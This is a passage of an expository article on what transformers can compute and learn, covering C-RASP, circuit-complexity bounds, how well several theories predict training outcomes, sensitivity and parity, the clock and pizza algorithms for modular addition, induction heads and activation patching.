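Yang and Chiang therefore designed C-RASP, a more limited language that compiles exactly into a softmax transformer with normalisation, for inputs of any length. Counting is the only operation in C-RASP that moves information between positions. The expression #[*j* ≤ *i*] *P*(*j*) means the number of positions up to *i* where *P* is true. The other operations, such as adding or comparing counts and combining true-or-false values, use only information already at one position.

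In C-RASP, majority takes three lines:

| Program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C₁(*i*) := #[*j* ≤ *i*] Q₁(*j*) | Number of 1s up to position *i* |
| C₀(*i*) := #[*j* ≤ *i*] Q₀(*j*) | Number of 0s up to position *i* |
| M(*i*) := C₀(*i*) < C₁(*i*) | True if there are more 1s than 0s |

Q₁(*j*) is true if token *j* is a 1, and Q₀(*j*) is true if it is a 0. The answer is the value of M at the last position.

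A single head can compute both counts if its query and key matrices are zero, because it then averages over every available token. With a start marker before the input, position *i* has *i* + 1 tokens to attend to. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding is 1 for the token "1", another is 1 for the token "0", and both are zero for the start marker. If the OV matrix copies these into two empty coordinates, the head writes C₁(*i*)/(*i* + 1) and C₀(*i*)/(*i* + 1). On the input "0 1 1 0 1", the values at the last position are 3/6 and 2/6.

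The MLP then has to compare them. Dividing both counts by *i* + 1 doesn't change which is larger, but it shrinks the difference, so a lead of one in a million tokens becomes about 0.000001. Let *X* be the whole number C₁ − C₀. Yang and Chiang's MLP computes

[min(½, *X* − ½) − min(0, *X*)] / (*i* + 1)

This equals ½/(*i* + 1) if *X* is at least 1, and −½/(*i* + 1) otherwise. In the example *X* is 1, so the result is 1/12. An MLP with ReLU can compute a minimum because min(*x*, *y*) = *x* − ReLU(*x* − *y*). The MLP gets the value 1/(*i* + 1) from attention, which averages a coordinate that is 1 only at the start marker.

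The construction has now given every coordinate the same absolute value, so the next normalisation scales each one to exactly 1 or −1, whatever the input length. This also overwrites the counts, so the program has to finish all its comparisons in the same layer.

Neither the weights nor the width of the stream depends on the input's length. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) gives a sufficient width of twice the number of variables in the program, plus a constant. Majority has five variables if Q₁ and Q₀ count as two, so about ten numbers per token are enough, and overlapping directions might allow fewer.

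A C-RASP program can also check whether brackets balance. It counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position, then counts the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. The brackets balance if there are no such positions and the final totals are equal. The second count depends on a comparison of earlier counts, so the program takes two layers. Yang and Chiang suspected but did not prove that C-RASP can't detect two a's in a row or match two kinds of bracket.

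### Upper bounds from circuits

A C-RASP program proves that some weights solve a task. To prove that no weights do, researchers compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each compute one bit from other bits. Each input length has its own circuit. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

AC⁰ is the class of tasks that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve, where "constant" means that the same depth limit applies to all input lengths. The number of gates can grow no faster than a polynomial in the input length *n*, such as *n*², and each AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs. TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a set value.

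A single threshold gate can compute majority, while parity takes two levels of gates. For each *k* from 1 to *n*, the input length, one gate in the first level tests whether the input has at least *k* 1s. The second level adds the results with alternating signs. If the input has three 1s, the first three gates output 1 and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means odd. If it has four, the sum is 0, which means even. AC⁰ contains neither parity nor majority.

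The earliest limits on transformers assumed hard attention, in which a head copies only from the position with the highest score. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved that a hard-attention transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads can't compute parity at every input length. The proof fixes a small fraction of the input bits, chosen to score so highly that the heads attend to almost none of the others. Repeating this for each layer leaves an output that depends on at most a constant number of bits, however long the input is. A long enough input therefore has an unfixed bit that doesn't affect the output, even though flipping it changes the parity.

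Hahn's argument holds whatever the MLPs compute, so more powerful ones wouldn't help. But it doesn't apply to tasks where a single symbol can determine the answer. For example, to check that a string contains only 1s, a head can look for a 0.

*Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) generalised this limit by showing that everything such a transformer can recognise is in AC⁰, which rules out majority as well. This doesn't conflict with the C-RASP construction, because a head with zero query and key matrices averages over all positions, which a hard-attention head can't do. The paper also studies heads that average over all positions tied for the highest score, and these can compute majority.

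*Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) proves that transformers with this kind of averaging stay within TC⁰ if they use floating-point numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved the same for softmax attention with logarithmic precision, where the number of bits per value can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length *n*. Averaging requires some growth because telling 1/*n* from zero takes about log₂ *n* bits, which is 10 bits for 1,024 tokens and 20 for a million. Threshold circuits can do the sums and divisions in attention at constant depth, so the circuit for a fixed number of layers also has constant depth.

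A fixed number of layers limits how many steps a transformer can compute in sequence, each depending on the last, in one pass. GPT-2 small always applies 24 blocks in sequence, and a longer input adds work within each block without adding blocks. If the obvious method for a task takes *n* successive steps on an input of length *n*, one pass can solve the task at every length only if another method needs a number of successive steps that doesn't grow with *n*.

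A threshold circuit can compute parity by testing all the possible totals of 1s at once, rather than updating "odd" or "even" after every bit. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for evaluating logical formulas with unlimited nesting. Most complexity theorists expect that none exists, but this is unproven.

TC⁰ is only an upper bound. It contains parity, but this doesn't show that a given type of transformer can compute parity.

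### What another layer adds

For one type of transformer, the upper and lower bounds match. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) proved that masked softmax transformers with *k* layers and no position embeddings recognise exactly the same languages as C-RASP programs of depth *k*. A program's depth is the number of counts nested inside one another, which is one for majority and two for balanced brackets.

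The proof assumes that the transformer rounds its numbers to a fixed precision, except for the sums inside attention, which grow with the input. If it also rounded each token's share of attention, every share would become zero on a long enough input. No transformer of this type can compute parity in one pass at every length, because C-RASP can't express parity (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025, *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*). The equivalence preserves depth but not size. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) prove in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that C-RASP needs exponentially large programs for a lookup task that softmax attention does efficiently.

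Yang and colleagues then proved that each extra layer makes new tasks possible. Their example task is recognising strings with a given number of alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a's. For instance, "aabbba" has three blocks. A transformer with *k* + 1 layers can recognise the strings with exactly *k* + 1 blocks, but one with *k* layers can't do so for strings of every length.

A program can track blocks of a's and b's by nesting counts. It counts the b's that have an a somewhere before them, then the a's that have such a b before them, and so on. Each new count depends on the previous one and takes another layer. A depth-one program can only compare totals and check the last symbol, so it can't distinguish "aabb" from "abab".

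To extend this to greater depths, Yang and colleagues plotted strings as paths on a grid, with the number of a's so far on one axis and the number of b's on the other. An innermost comparison such as "twice the a's is at most three times the b's" is true on one side of a straight line and false on the other. If the strings are long enough, the grid contains a large rectangle that none of these lines crosses. While a path stays inside it, the answers to the innermost comparisons don't change, so constants can replace them. This gives a program with one less level of nesting, which must still be right for strings whose paths pass through the rectangle.

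Repeating this reduces a program of depth *k* to depth one. The reduced program would still have to distinguish two strings with the same numbers of a's and b's, one with *k* + 1 blocks and the other with *k* + 3. It can't, so the original program couldn't have worked.

Trained transformers fitted the theory closely. Yang and colleagues used a slightly easier task, predicting which symbols could come next in a valid string. For this task, *k* layers are enough for *k* + 2 blocks but not for *k* + 3. They trained on strings of 201 to 250 symbols, tested on lengths up to 400, and marked a string as correct only if every prediction was right.

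| Layers | Most blocks the theory allows | Accuracy at that number | Accuracy with one more block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 22% |
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 51% |
| 3 | 5 | 100% | 37% |
| 4 | 6 | 100% | 49% |

The match was weaker for the deepest models. With ten layers, accuracy on twelve blocks was only 62%, although the theory implies that suitable weights exist.

Some chains of steps can be computed with fewer layers than steps. Take a chain of *k* induction steps, where each step starts from the token that the previous one found. If every position records where one step leads, the next layer can read the record at that destination and find where two steps lead. Another layer gives four steps, and another gives eight. According to Yang and colleagues, Sanford and colleagues (2024) proved that a number of layers proportional to log *k* is enough, and that this many are necessary if a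 widely used conjecture holds.

Width can sometimes substitute for depth, but it may take much more width. Yang and colleagues also describe a 2025 proof by Chen, Peng and Wu about applying *k* + 1 functions in sequence, where the input specifies all the functions. A transformer with *k* + 1 layers needs a width that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input length, while one with *k* layers needs a width that grows as a power of the length itself.

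### Universal approximation and Turing completeness

Two well-known results seem to contradict these limits. In *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?*, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved that transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences of vectors to sequences of vectors with arbitrarily small average error. But the theorem applies to sequences of a fixed length, with vectors in a bounded region, and the number of layers may grow with the length and the accuracy required. It therefore guarantees a network for parity on 100 bits and another, perhaps much larger, for parity on 200, but not one network for both.

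A fixed architecture can't compute every function, even on inputs of one moderate length. If GPT-2 small stores each of its 124,439,808 parameters in 16 bits, its weights take up about 1.99 billion bits, so they have at most 2 to the power of about 1.99 billion settings. A yes-or-no function of 31 bits has one answer for each of its 2³¹ (about 2.15 billion) inputs, so there are 2 to the power of about 2.15 billion such functions. GPT-2 small therefore can't compute most of them, whatever its weights.

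The other result is that transformers can be Turing-complete if they write intermediate tokens, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This means they can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited time and memory. Transformers gain this ability because each token they write becomes part of the next pass's input, so the text acts as memory and each pass adds another full stack of layers to the computation.

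A model can compute parity over several passes if it can write A's and B's after the input. On each pass, it compares the number of letters it has written with the number of 1s in the input. If it has written fewer letters, it adds an A when there are equally many A's and B's so far, and a B otherwise. Once the numbers match, it stops and answers "even" if there are as many A's as B's, and "odd" otherwise. For the input "1 0 1 1", it writes "A B A" and answers "odd". Each pass only counts and compares, which C-RASP can do at depth one, but the number of passes grows with the number of 1s.

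Earlier proofs of Turing completeness, beginning with one by Pérez and colleagues in 2019, relied on hard attention. Jiang and colleagues gave the first proof for softmax attention in November 2025. They simulated a counter machine, which has a finite set of states and a few whole-number counters. At each step, the machine checks which counters are zero, adds a fixed amount to each one and changes state. Counter machines are also Turing-complete, and simulating one doesn't require attention to pick out the exact position of a machine's head, as simulating a Turing machine directly would. They suit attention because the model can recover every counter from a written list of past steps. It counts how often each kind of step appears, multiplies each count by the amount that step adds to the counter, and sums the results.

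Without position information, this construction handles only inputs where the counts of each symbol contain all the relevant information, such as a number written as a row of identical marks. C-RASP programs with intermediate tokens can't even recognise palindromes. Jiang and colleagues extended the result to all inputs by adding relative position encodings, which adjust attention scores according to where two tokens are relative to each other. Their proof also multiplies attention scores by log *n*, which lets a head concentrate on a few tokens however long the input is, and allows neurons that switch abruptly from 0 to 1.

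These results are compatible because they hold under different conditions:

| Result | Input length | Size of the network | Attention and precision | Intermediate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximates any continuous function (Yun and colleagues) | Fixed in advance | Layers can grow with length and accuracy | Softmax, exact numbers | None |
| Can't compute parity (Hahn); stays within AC⁰ (Hao and colleagues) | Every length | Fixed layers and heads | Hard attention | None |
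| Stays within TC⁰ (Merrill and Sabharwal) | Every length | Fixed layers | Softmax, logarithmic precision | None |
| Equals C-RASP at each depth (Yang and colleagues) | Every length | Fixed layers and width | Softmax, fixed precision except inside attention | None |
| Turing-complete (Jiang and colleagues) | Every length | Fixed layers and width | Softmax with scores multiplied by log *n*, relative positions | No limit |

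A real model has a finite context window. GPT-2 accepts 1,024 tokens, including any it has generated, so it can't meet the last row's condition. A proof that a design fails at some length doesn't establish whether that length fits within the window. Yang and colleagues proved a version of their depth limit for transformers with common position encodings, using a different set of strings. They left these encodings out of their experiments because they expected the failures to appear only on extremely long inputs.

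## Which of those programs does training find?

Training starts from one random setting of a transformer's weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss, so it can miss a solution that exists. For example, a two-layer C-RASP program checks whether brackets are balanced in strings of any length. But when Altabaa and colleagues trained 135 transformers with two to eight layers on strings of up to 32 bracket pairs, only one still worked on 256 pairs.

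### Seven theories and 19 tasks

That experiment was part of a larger comparison, published in October 2026, of the predictions of seven theories with the results of training. Six of the theories concern expressivity: AC⁰, TC⁰, C-RASP, star-free languages, massively parallel computation (MPC) and bounded attention prefix oracles (BAPO). Star-free languages are exactly the languages that masked transformers with hard attention can recognise. MPC treats tokens as machines that exchange messages in rounds, and BAPO limits how much information can pass from the earlier part of an input to the later part. The seventh theory, sensitivity, concerns learning.

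Each theory classifies tasks as easy or hard, and Altabaa and colleagues proved many of the missing predictions. Their 19 tasks include functions of a whole bit string, such as majority and parity, and functions of two or three fixed positions that the model has to learn. They also include lookups by position, binary addition, bracket languages, chains of induction steps, and questions about graphs, such as whether a path connects two nodes.

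They ran three tests:

- *Same length.* They trained a transformer with four layers, four heads per layer and a width of 256 from scratch on each task, with inputs of one size between 8 and 256. Every run took 2,048 steps, with between 256 and 65,536 different examples. A task counted as easy if at least one of five runs reached 90% at size 256, on a scale where the best constant answer scores zero for most tasks.
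- *Longer inputs.* They trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested up to 256, with three model sizes and nine ways of encoding position. A single trained model had to stay above 90% at every size.
- *Pretrained models.* They gave five language models, dating from July 2024 to March 2026, a description of each task and three solved examples. They switched off reasoning, because the theories describe a single pass.

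The table shows how many outcomes each theory predicted correctly. Sensitivity applies to fewer tasks than the other theories. The last row, calculated from the results, gives the score for a rule that labels every task hard.

| Theory | Same length (of 19) | Longer inputs (of 16) | Pretrained (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
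| TC⁰ | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| "Every task is hard" | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP did best of the six expressivity theories in all three tests, but the last row gives a baseline for judging the scores. The small models failed 11 of the 19 tasks in the same-length test, so predicting failure on every task would have beaten TC⁰. On the pretrained models, it would have beaten every theory.

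Predictions of failure were also more reliable than predictions of success. Across all seven theories, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions in the same-length test were right, compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" ones. This is partly because most tasks turned out to be hard. An "easy" prediction can also fail in more ways, since training may not find weights that a handwritten construction proves exist. TC⁰ is an upper bound, so "easy" there means only that the theory doesn't rule the task out, which was true of 17 of the 19 tasks.

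The way a model is trained can determine whether it learns a task. Checking whether a graph contains a given edge takes only a lookup, but the small transformer failed to learn it when the training data labelled only the final answer. Altabaa and colleagues moved the question in front of the list of edges and labelled each edge as a match or not. With these two changes, the same architecture learned the task at every size except 128, where its best run reached 87%.

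The pretrained models did well only at detecting whether an item was present in a bit string or a list of edges. On long inputs, they failed at majority, which the small models learned easily. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most tasks up to size 128, but not the bracket tasks or binary addition. These results are weak evidence about the architecture alone, because the models also differ in their tokenizers, their training text and everything else they learned.

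### Retrieval and the price of counting

C-RASP's predictions were wrong on three tasks in the same-length test. It predicted success on brackets with unlimited nesting, but the small model failed beyond 64 pairs. It also predicted failure on looking up a symbol by its position and on a single induction step, but the model learned both.

C-RASP can only count, whereas attention can select a token by its content. Altabaa and colleagues calculated the effect of this difference in a lookup task. The input lists 2ᵐ keys, each a different string of *m* signs (+1 or −1), and gives each key a value of +1 or −1. The last token repeats one key, and the model must output that key's value.

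One softmax head can do this with a width of *m* + 2. Its score is a multiple of the dot product between the query and a key, which is *m* for the matching key and falls by 2 for each sign that differs. Multiplying the scores by ½ ln(3*m*) makes every differing sign divide a key's attention by 3*m*. With *m* = 20, there are about a million keys, and the attention on all the wrong ones, relative to the right one, adds up to

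(1 + 1/60)²⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.39

The right key therefore outweighs all the others combined. The query token has a value of zero, so the sign of the output is correct.

A C-RASP program has to prepare for every possible question. Let *L* = 2ᵐ be the number of keys. Before the last token arrives, a program with *s* counts can be in at most (*L* + 1)ˢ different states, because each count lies between 0 and *L*. There are 2ᴸ ways to assign the values, and any two of them give different answers to some question, so the program needs a different state for each:

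(*L* + 1)ˢ ≥ 2ᴸ, and therefore *s* ≥ *L* / log₂(*L* + 1)

For *m* = 20, that is at least 52,429 counts, compared with 22 numbers per token for the softmax head. By a similar argument, a four-layer transformer with 16-bit numbers would need a width of at least 7,282 if its heads always averaged over every token.

Size doesn't explain the error on the induction step, though. With a fixed alphabet, a C-RASP program for that step could be turned into one that detects two b's with no a between them, which no C-RASP program of any size can do. The softmax transformers equivalent to C-RASP, which have no position encodings, can't do it either. The models that still performed an induction step on longer inputs used relative position encodings, so information about position may matter here as much as selection by content.

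Chains of induction steps were much harder to learn. In the same-length test, the four-layer model solved two-step chains only on inputs of eight symbols and never solved three-step chains, although every theory except C-RASP predicted that both would be easy.

### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity is the clearest failure of training. Eight bits form only 256 strings, and the small model was trained on each of them about 2,048 times over 2,048 steps. With a training set of 65,536 examples, the model's accuracy on those same examples was still between 49.7% and 59.1% across five runs. Its layers have about three million parameters, more than enough to store 256 answers. Proofs that a design can't compute parity at every length don't explain this failure at length eight.

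Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. On 101 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 101 because any flip changes the answer. Majority has about 8, because a single bit matters only when the vote is nearly tied, and "what is the first bit?" has 1. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) compares low sensitivity to smoothness in continuous functions.

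If a head averages over *n* tokens, flipping one bit changes its output by only about 1/*n*. To compute parity, later steps have to turn that tiny difference into the opposite answer. They can use very large weights or rely on normalisation, which magnifies small differences when it divides by a very small standard deviation. Hahn and Rofin proved that the weights or the magnification must grow with input length.

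This makes the solution fragile, because a slight change to the weights can remove the magnification. For a model whose answers are +1 and −1, their theorem says that an arbitrarily small random change to the weights has this effect on long enough inputs:

average squared change in the output ≥ average sensitivity / *n* − a term that shrinks exponentially with width

For parity, the first term is 1, as large a change as replacing every answer with zero. Weights that compute parity on long inputs therefore sit in a very narrow valley of the loss, which gradient descent is unlikely to reach. For majority, sensitivity grows only as √*n*, so the first term approaches zero and the theorem predicts no such problem.

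Experimental results were consistent with this account. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of length 4 to 30 and measured how much small random changes to the weights disturbed the output. The disturbance rose steadily with length for parity. For majority, the first bit and the mean, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly rose. In another experiment, they trained transformers on part of the input-output table of a random function of ten bits. The models completed the table with a function less sensitive than the true one.

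The theorem concerns very long inputs and transformers without a mask, and it describes the shape of the loss rather than the path training takes, so it can't by itself predict failure at eight bits. Hahn and Rofin got some models to fit parity at fixed lengths up to 30, using a different training setup and discarding runs that didn't converge, so the failure at eight bits must depend partly on the training setup. Altabaa and colleagues still suspect that sensitivity is closest to the real reason.

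However, sensitivity can't fully explain what is hard to learn. The small transformer could learn the parity of two or three fixed bits, but not of two or three bits whose positions were given in the input, even though both tasks depend on equally few bits.

Intermediate tokens remove the difficulty with parity. If a model writes the running parity after each bit, each step depends only on the previous result and the next bit. In Hahn and Rofin's tests, models trained this way remained insensitive to small changes in the weights even at lengths around 300.

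Simple programs may be easier to find because many settings of the weights implement them. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* analyses a learner that draws weights at random until they fit all the training examples. If a small C-RASP program solves the task, the number of examples that is enough for this learner grows in proportion to the model's depth times its width, while a standard argument would give depth times width squared. In practice, transformers are trained with gradient descent, and the paper reports no experiments, so the result only suggests that gradient descent may also favour simple programs.

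### Inputs longer than those in training

A model that has learned a general rule should keep working when inputs get longer. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers do this when a short RASP program solves the task. Huang, Yang and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for C-RASP in 2025, but for an idealised learner that picks the simplest transformer that is right on every input up to some length. If C-RASP can express the task and that length is large enough, the chosen transformer is right at all lengths.

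The theorem gives no bound on how long the training inputs must be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute this length in general, even for programs of depth two. A sufficient length exists for any limit on program size, because only finitely many programs fit within the limit, but that length grows faster than any computable function as the limit rises.

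The proof uses equations with whole-number solutions:

1. A string can represent values for the unknowns, with the number of x's standing for *x*, the number of y's for *y*, and so on. A program can accept only the strings whose counts solve a given set of equations. For *x* + *y* = *z*, it compares the counts directly. Multiplication takes a more elaborate construction.
2. If we could compute a sufficient training length, we could test every string up to that length. A program that rejected all of them would have to reject every string, because it would agree with the program that accepts nothing.
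3. This would tell us whether any set of such equations has a solution. Matiyasevich's answer to Hilbert's tenth problem showed that no algorithm can do that.

This result covers the worst case. Chen and colleagues had already found computable bounds for C-RASP programs of depth one, and majority needs only fairly short strings. Yang, Bergsträßer and their colleagues showed that if a transformer also rounds the numbers inside attention to a fixed precision, as real hardware does, strings up to a length exponential in the program's size are enough and sometimes necessary. Both results assume a learner that sees every string up to the given length and fits them all perfectly, which real training doesn't do.

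Success on longer inputs depends heavily on how the model represents position. Altabaa and colleagues found no encoding that worked for every task. Sine-wave encodings worked for looking up one of the first 20 positions, relative encodings worked for an induction step, and leaving out the encoding worked for brackets with unlimited nesting. Making the model larger may not help. Yang, Bergsträßer and their colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but couldn't add 20-digit ones.

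### Turning trained weights back into programs

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tested whether a model that handles longer inputs contains a short program. Their method does the reverse of Tracr, translating a trained GPT-2-style model into a RASP-like program with one variable for each pathway through the model. It then deletes parts that make little difference to the output and tries to replace the remaining matrices with simple operations such as "select equal tokens".

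The first translation can be very long. For finding the most common character in a string, a one-layer model translated into 56 lines and a four-layer model into 16,201,616. Both shrank to the same three-line program, which averages over all the tokens and outputs the most frequent one.

Huang, Bakalova and their colleagues trained small models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the model's output on at least 90% of inputs.

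| Tasks | Model worked on longer inputs | Decompiled | Model failed on longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The program for copying a string without repeated tokens was the two-step induction circuit, though nobody had told the software to look for it.

The pattern supports the conjecture that models generalise to longer inputs when they have learned a short program, but five formal-language models generalised and the method still failed to decompile them. The method works only if constants can replace the divisors in normalisation, so a failure doesn't prove that a model contains no short program. All the models were small, and each learned a single task.

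### One task, two circuits

Training on the same task can produce different programs. When the strings to copy could repeat single tokens but not pairs, Huang, Bakalova and their colleagues extracted one program that combined three neighbouring tokens in an MLP and another that used attention alone.

Modular addition is the best-studied example. The model receives *a* and *b*, each between 0 and *p* − 1, and must output the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by *p*, as in clock arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with *p* = 113 and worked out the algorithm in its weights.

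The network places the numbers around a circle. For a whole number *k*, called the frequency, let *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The embedding represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and *b* in the same way. Attention and the MLP then multiply these values together to get the angle of the sum:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

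The score for each possible answer *c* is

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

For a given *c*, the values cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants, so one matrix can compute all the scores. The score is 1 when *c* is the right answer and lower otherwise. Adding *p* to the sum turns the angle through *k* full circles, which leaves the scores unchanged, so the network doesn't need a separate step to compute the remainder.

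If *p* = 5, *k* = 1, *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, the answer should be 2. Each unit is 72 degrees, so *a* is at 216 degrees and *b* is at 288.

1. The embeddings are (−0.809, −0.588) for *a* and (0.309, −0.951) for *b*.
2. The cosine of the sum is (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809. The sine is (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588. These belong to an angle of 144 degrees, which is two units.
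3. The scores for the answers 0 to 4 are −0.809, 0.309, 1, 0.309 and −0.809, so the model chooses 2.

With *p* = 113 and *k* = 1, the answers next to the right one would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 to distinguish them reliably. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 in total and its neighbours score about −2.

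Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* and found that some networks use another one, the pizza algorithm. It starts with the same circle but averages the two embeddings instead of multiplying them:

½[cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*)] = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)

½[sin(*wa*) + sin(*wb*)] = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)

The average lies on the line through the centre of the circle at half the angle of the sum, and the MLP has to double that angle. If the two averages are *X* and *Y*, then *X*² − *Y*² is proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)), and 2*XY* is proportional to sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) by the same factor. ReLU neurons can approximate both. But the strength of the signal now depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, as three pairs with the same answer show for *p* = 5 and *k* = 1:

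| *a*, *b* | Answer | Average of the embeddings | Its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | (0.309, 0.951) | 1.000 |
| 3, 4 | 2 | (−0.250, −0.769) | 0.809 |
| 0, 2 | 2 | (0.095, 0.294) | 0.309 |

When the two numbers lie almost opposite each other on the circle, they nearly cancel and that frequency gives almost no information, so a pizza network needs other frequencies to cover such pairs. The clock's signal is equally strong for every pair.

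Both algorithms can answer every question correctly, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues instead checked whether the score of the right answer varied with *a* − *b*. They also checked whether the two embeddings had interchangeable effects on the output, as they must if the network only averages them.

The strength of attention largely determined which algorithm appeared. Zhong and colleagues trained networks with attention ranging from a fixed uniform average to ordinary attention. Uniform attention can only add the embeddings, which favours the pizza algorithm, while ordinary attention can multiply information from one token by information from another, as the clock algorithm requires. Network width also mattered. The change from one algorithm to the other was abrupt, and some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel.

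### Sudden changes in training

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on only 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Within about 1,400 passes over the data, it had memorised those pairs but still failed on the rest. It kept failing for thousands more passes, then rather suddenly began to answer new pairs correctly, a pattern known as grokking. The change inside the network was more gradual. The clock circuit grew while the model still relied on memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs rose only when weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, had removed most of the memorisation. Networks can also learn parity abruptly. In Hahn and Rofin's successful runs on 25 bits, the loss fell suddenly to zero just as the weights entered a narrow valley.

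In language models, the best-known case is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracks models through training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed within a short window early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the small models. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the loss curve showed a bump. One-layer models, which can't form the standard two-head circuit, had no such bump. Changing the architecture so that each key could include information from the previous token made one-layer models go through the transition too.

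Induction circuits form abruptly partly because they are useless until all their parts exist. In a toy model, the benefit is the product of the strengths of three parts, which record the previous token, match it, and copy. Each part grows at a rate equal to the slope of the benefit with respect to its strength, which is the product of the other two strengths. If all three have the same strength *s*, each grows at a rate of *s*². Growth from 0.01 to 0.1 takes 90 units of time, and growth from 0.1 to 1 takes only 9. The loss would stay almost flat for most of training and then drop quickly, even though the weights change continuously.

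Later experiments separated real circuits into parts in this way. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) held selected parts of a small network in their finished state during training. They identified three interacting parts whose combined development produced the sudden drop in loss. They also found that networks formed several induction heads that partly duplicated one another, even when one could do the task.

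Circuits can keep changing after they form. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. The types of head needed for simple tasks appeared after a similar number of tokens at every model size. Other heads sometimes later took over the role of an individual head, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

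## How do researchers find the pathway a language model uses for a task?

Elhage and colleagues could read an induction circuit from the weights of a two-layer model partly because the model had no MLPs and only 24 heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, and their combined effects are much harder to work out from the weights alone. Researchers therefore usually pick one task, change something inside the model while it runs, and see whether its answer changes.

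### Activation patching

Ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it does. If zeroing a head's output ruins the answer to "The Colosseum is in", the head may have been processing the landmark, the grammar or the fact that the text is in English. Activation patching separates these possibilities by replacing the output with the one the same component produces on a similar prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use "The Louvre is in", which changes only the landmark. The experiment takes three passes:

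1. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and record the logits of "Rome" and "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Louvre is in", record the same two logits, and save the output of every component.
3. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but replace one component's output at one token with the saved output. Everything after that point runs as usual.

Suppose the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" is 4 in the first pass, −4 in the second and −2 in the third. The swap moved this difference by 6 of the 8 units that separate the two prompts, or 75%, so the swapped output carries much of the information about which landmark is in the prompt. Researchers repeat the third pass for other layers and tokens. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the method for non-experts, uses the same three passes and describes a line plot across layers as the usual way to present the results.

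The choice of second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where the model represents the language, while comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" shows which components select the fact to recall. The experiment cannot detect a component that gives the same output on both prompts, however important it is.

The direction of the swap matters too. Putting altered activations into the normal run tests whether a component is necessary for the answer, and putting normal activations into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that depends on two others, A and B:

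| What C needs | Altered A in the normal run | Normal A in the altered run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | The answer breaks | No change |
| Either A or B | No change | The answer returns |

A swap that changes nothing in one direction therefore doesn't show that a component is irrelevant.

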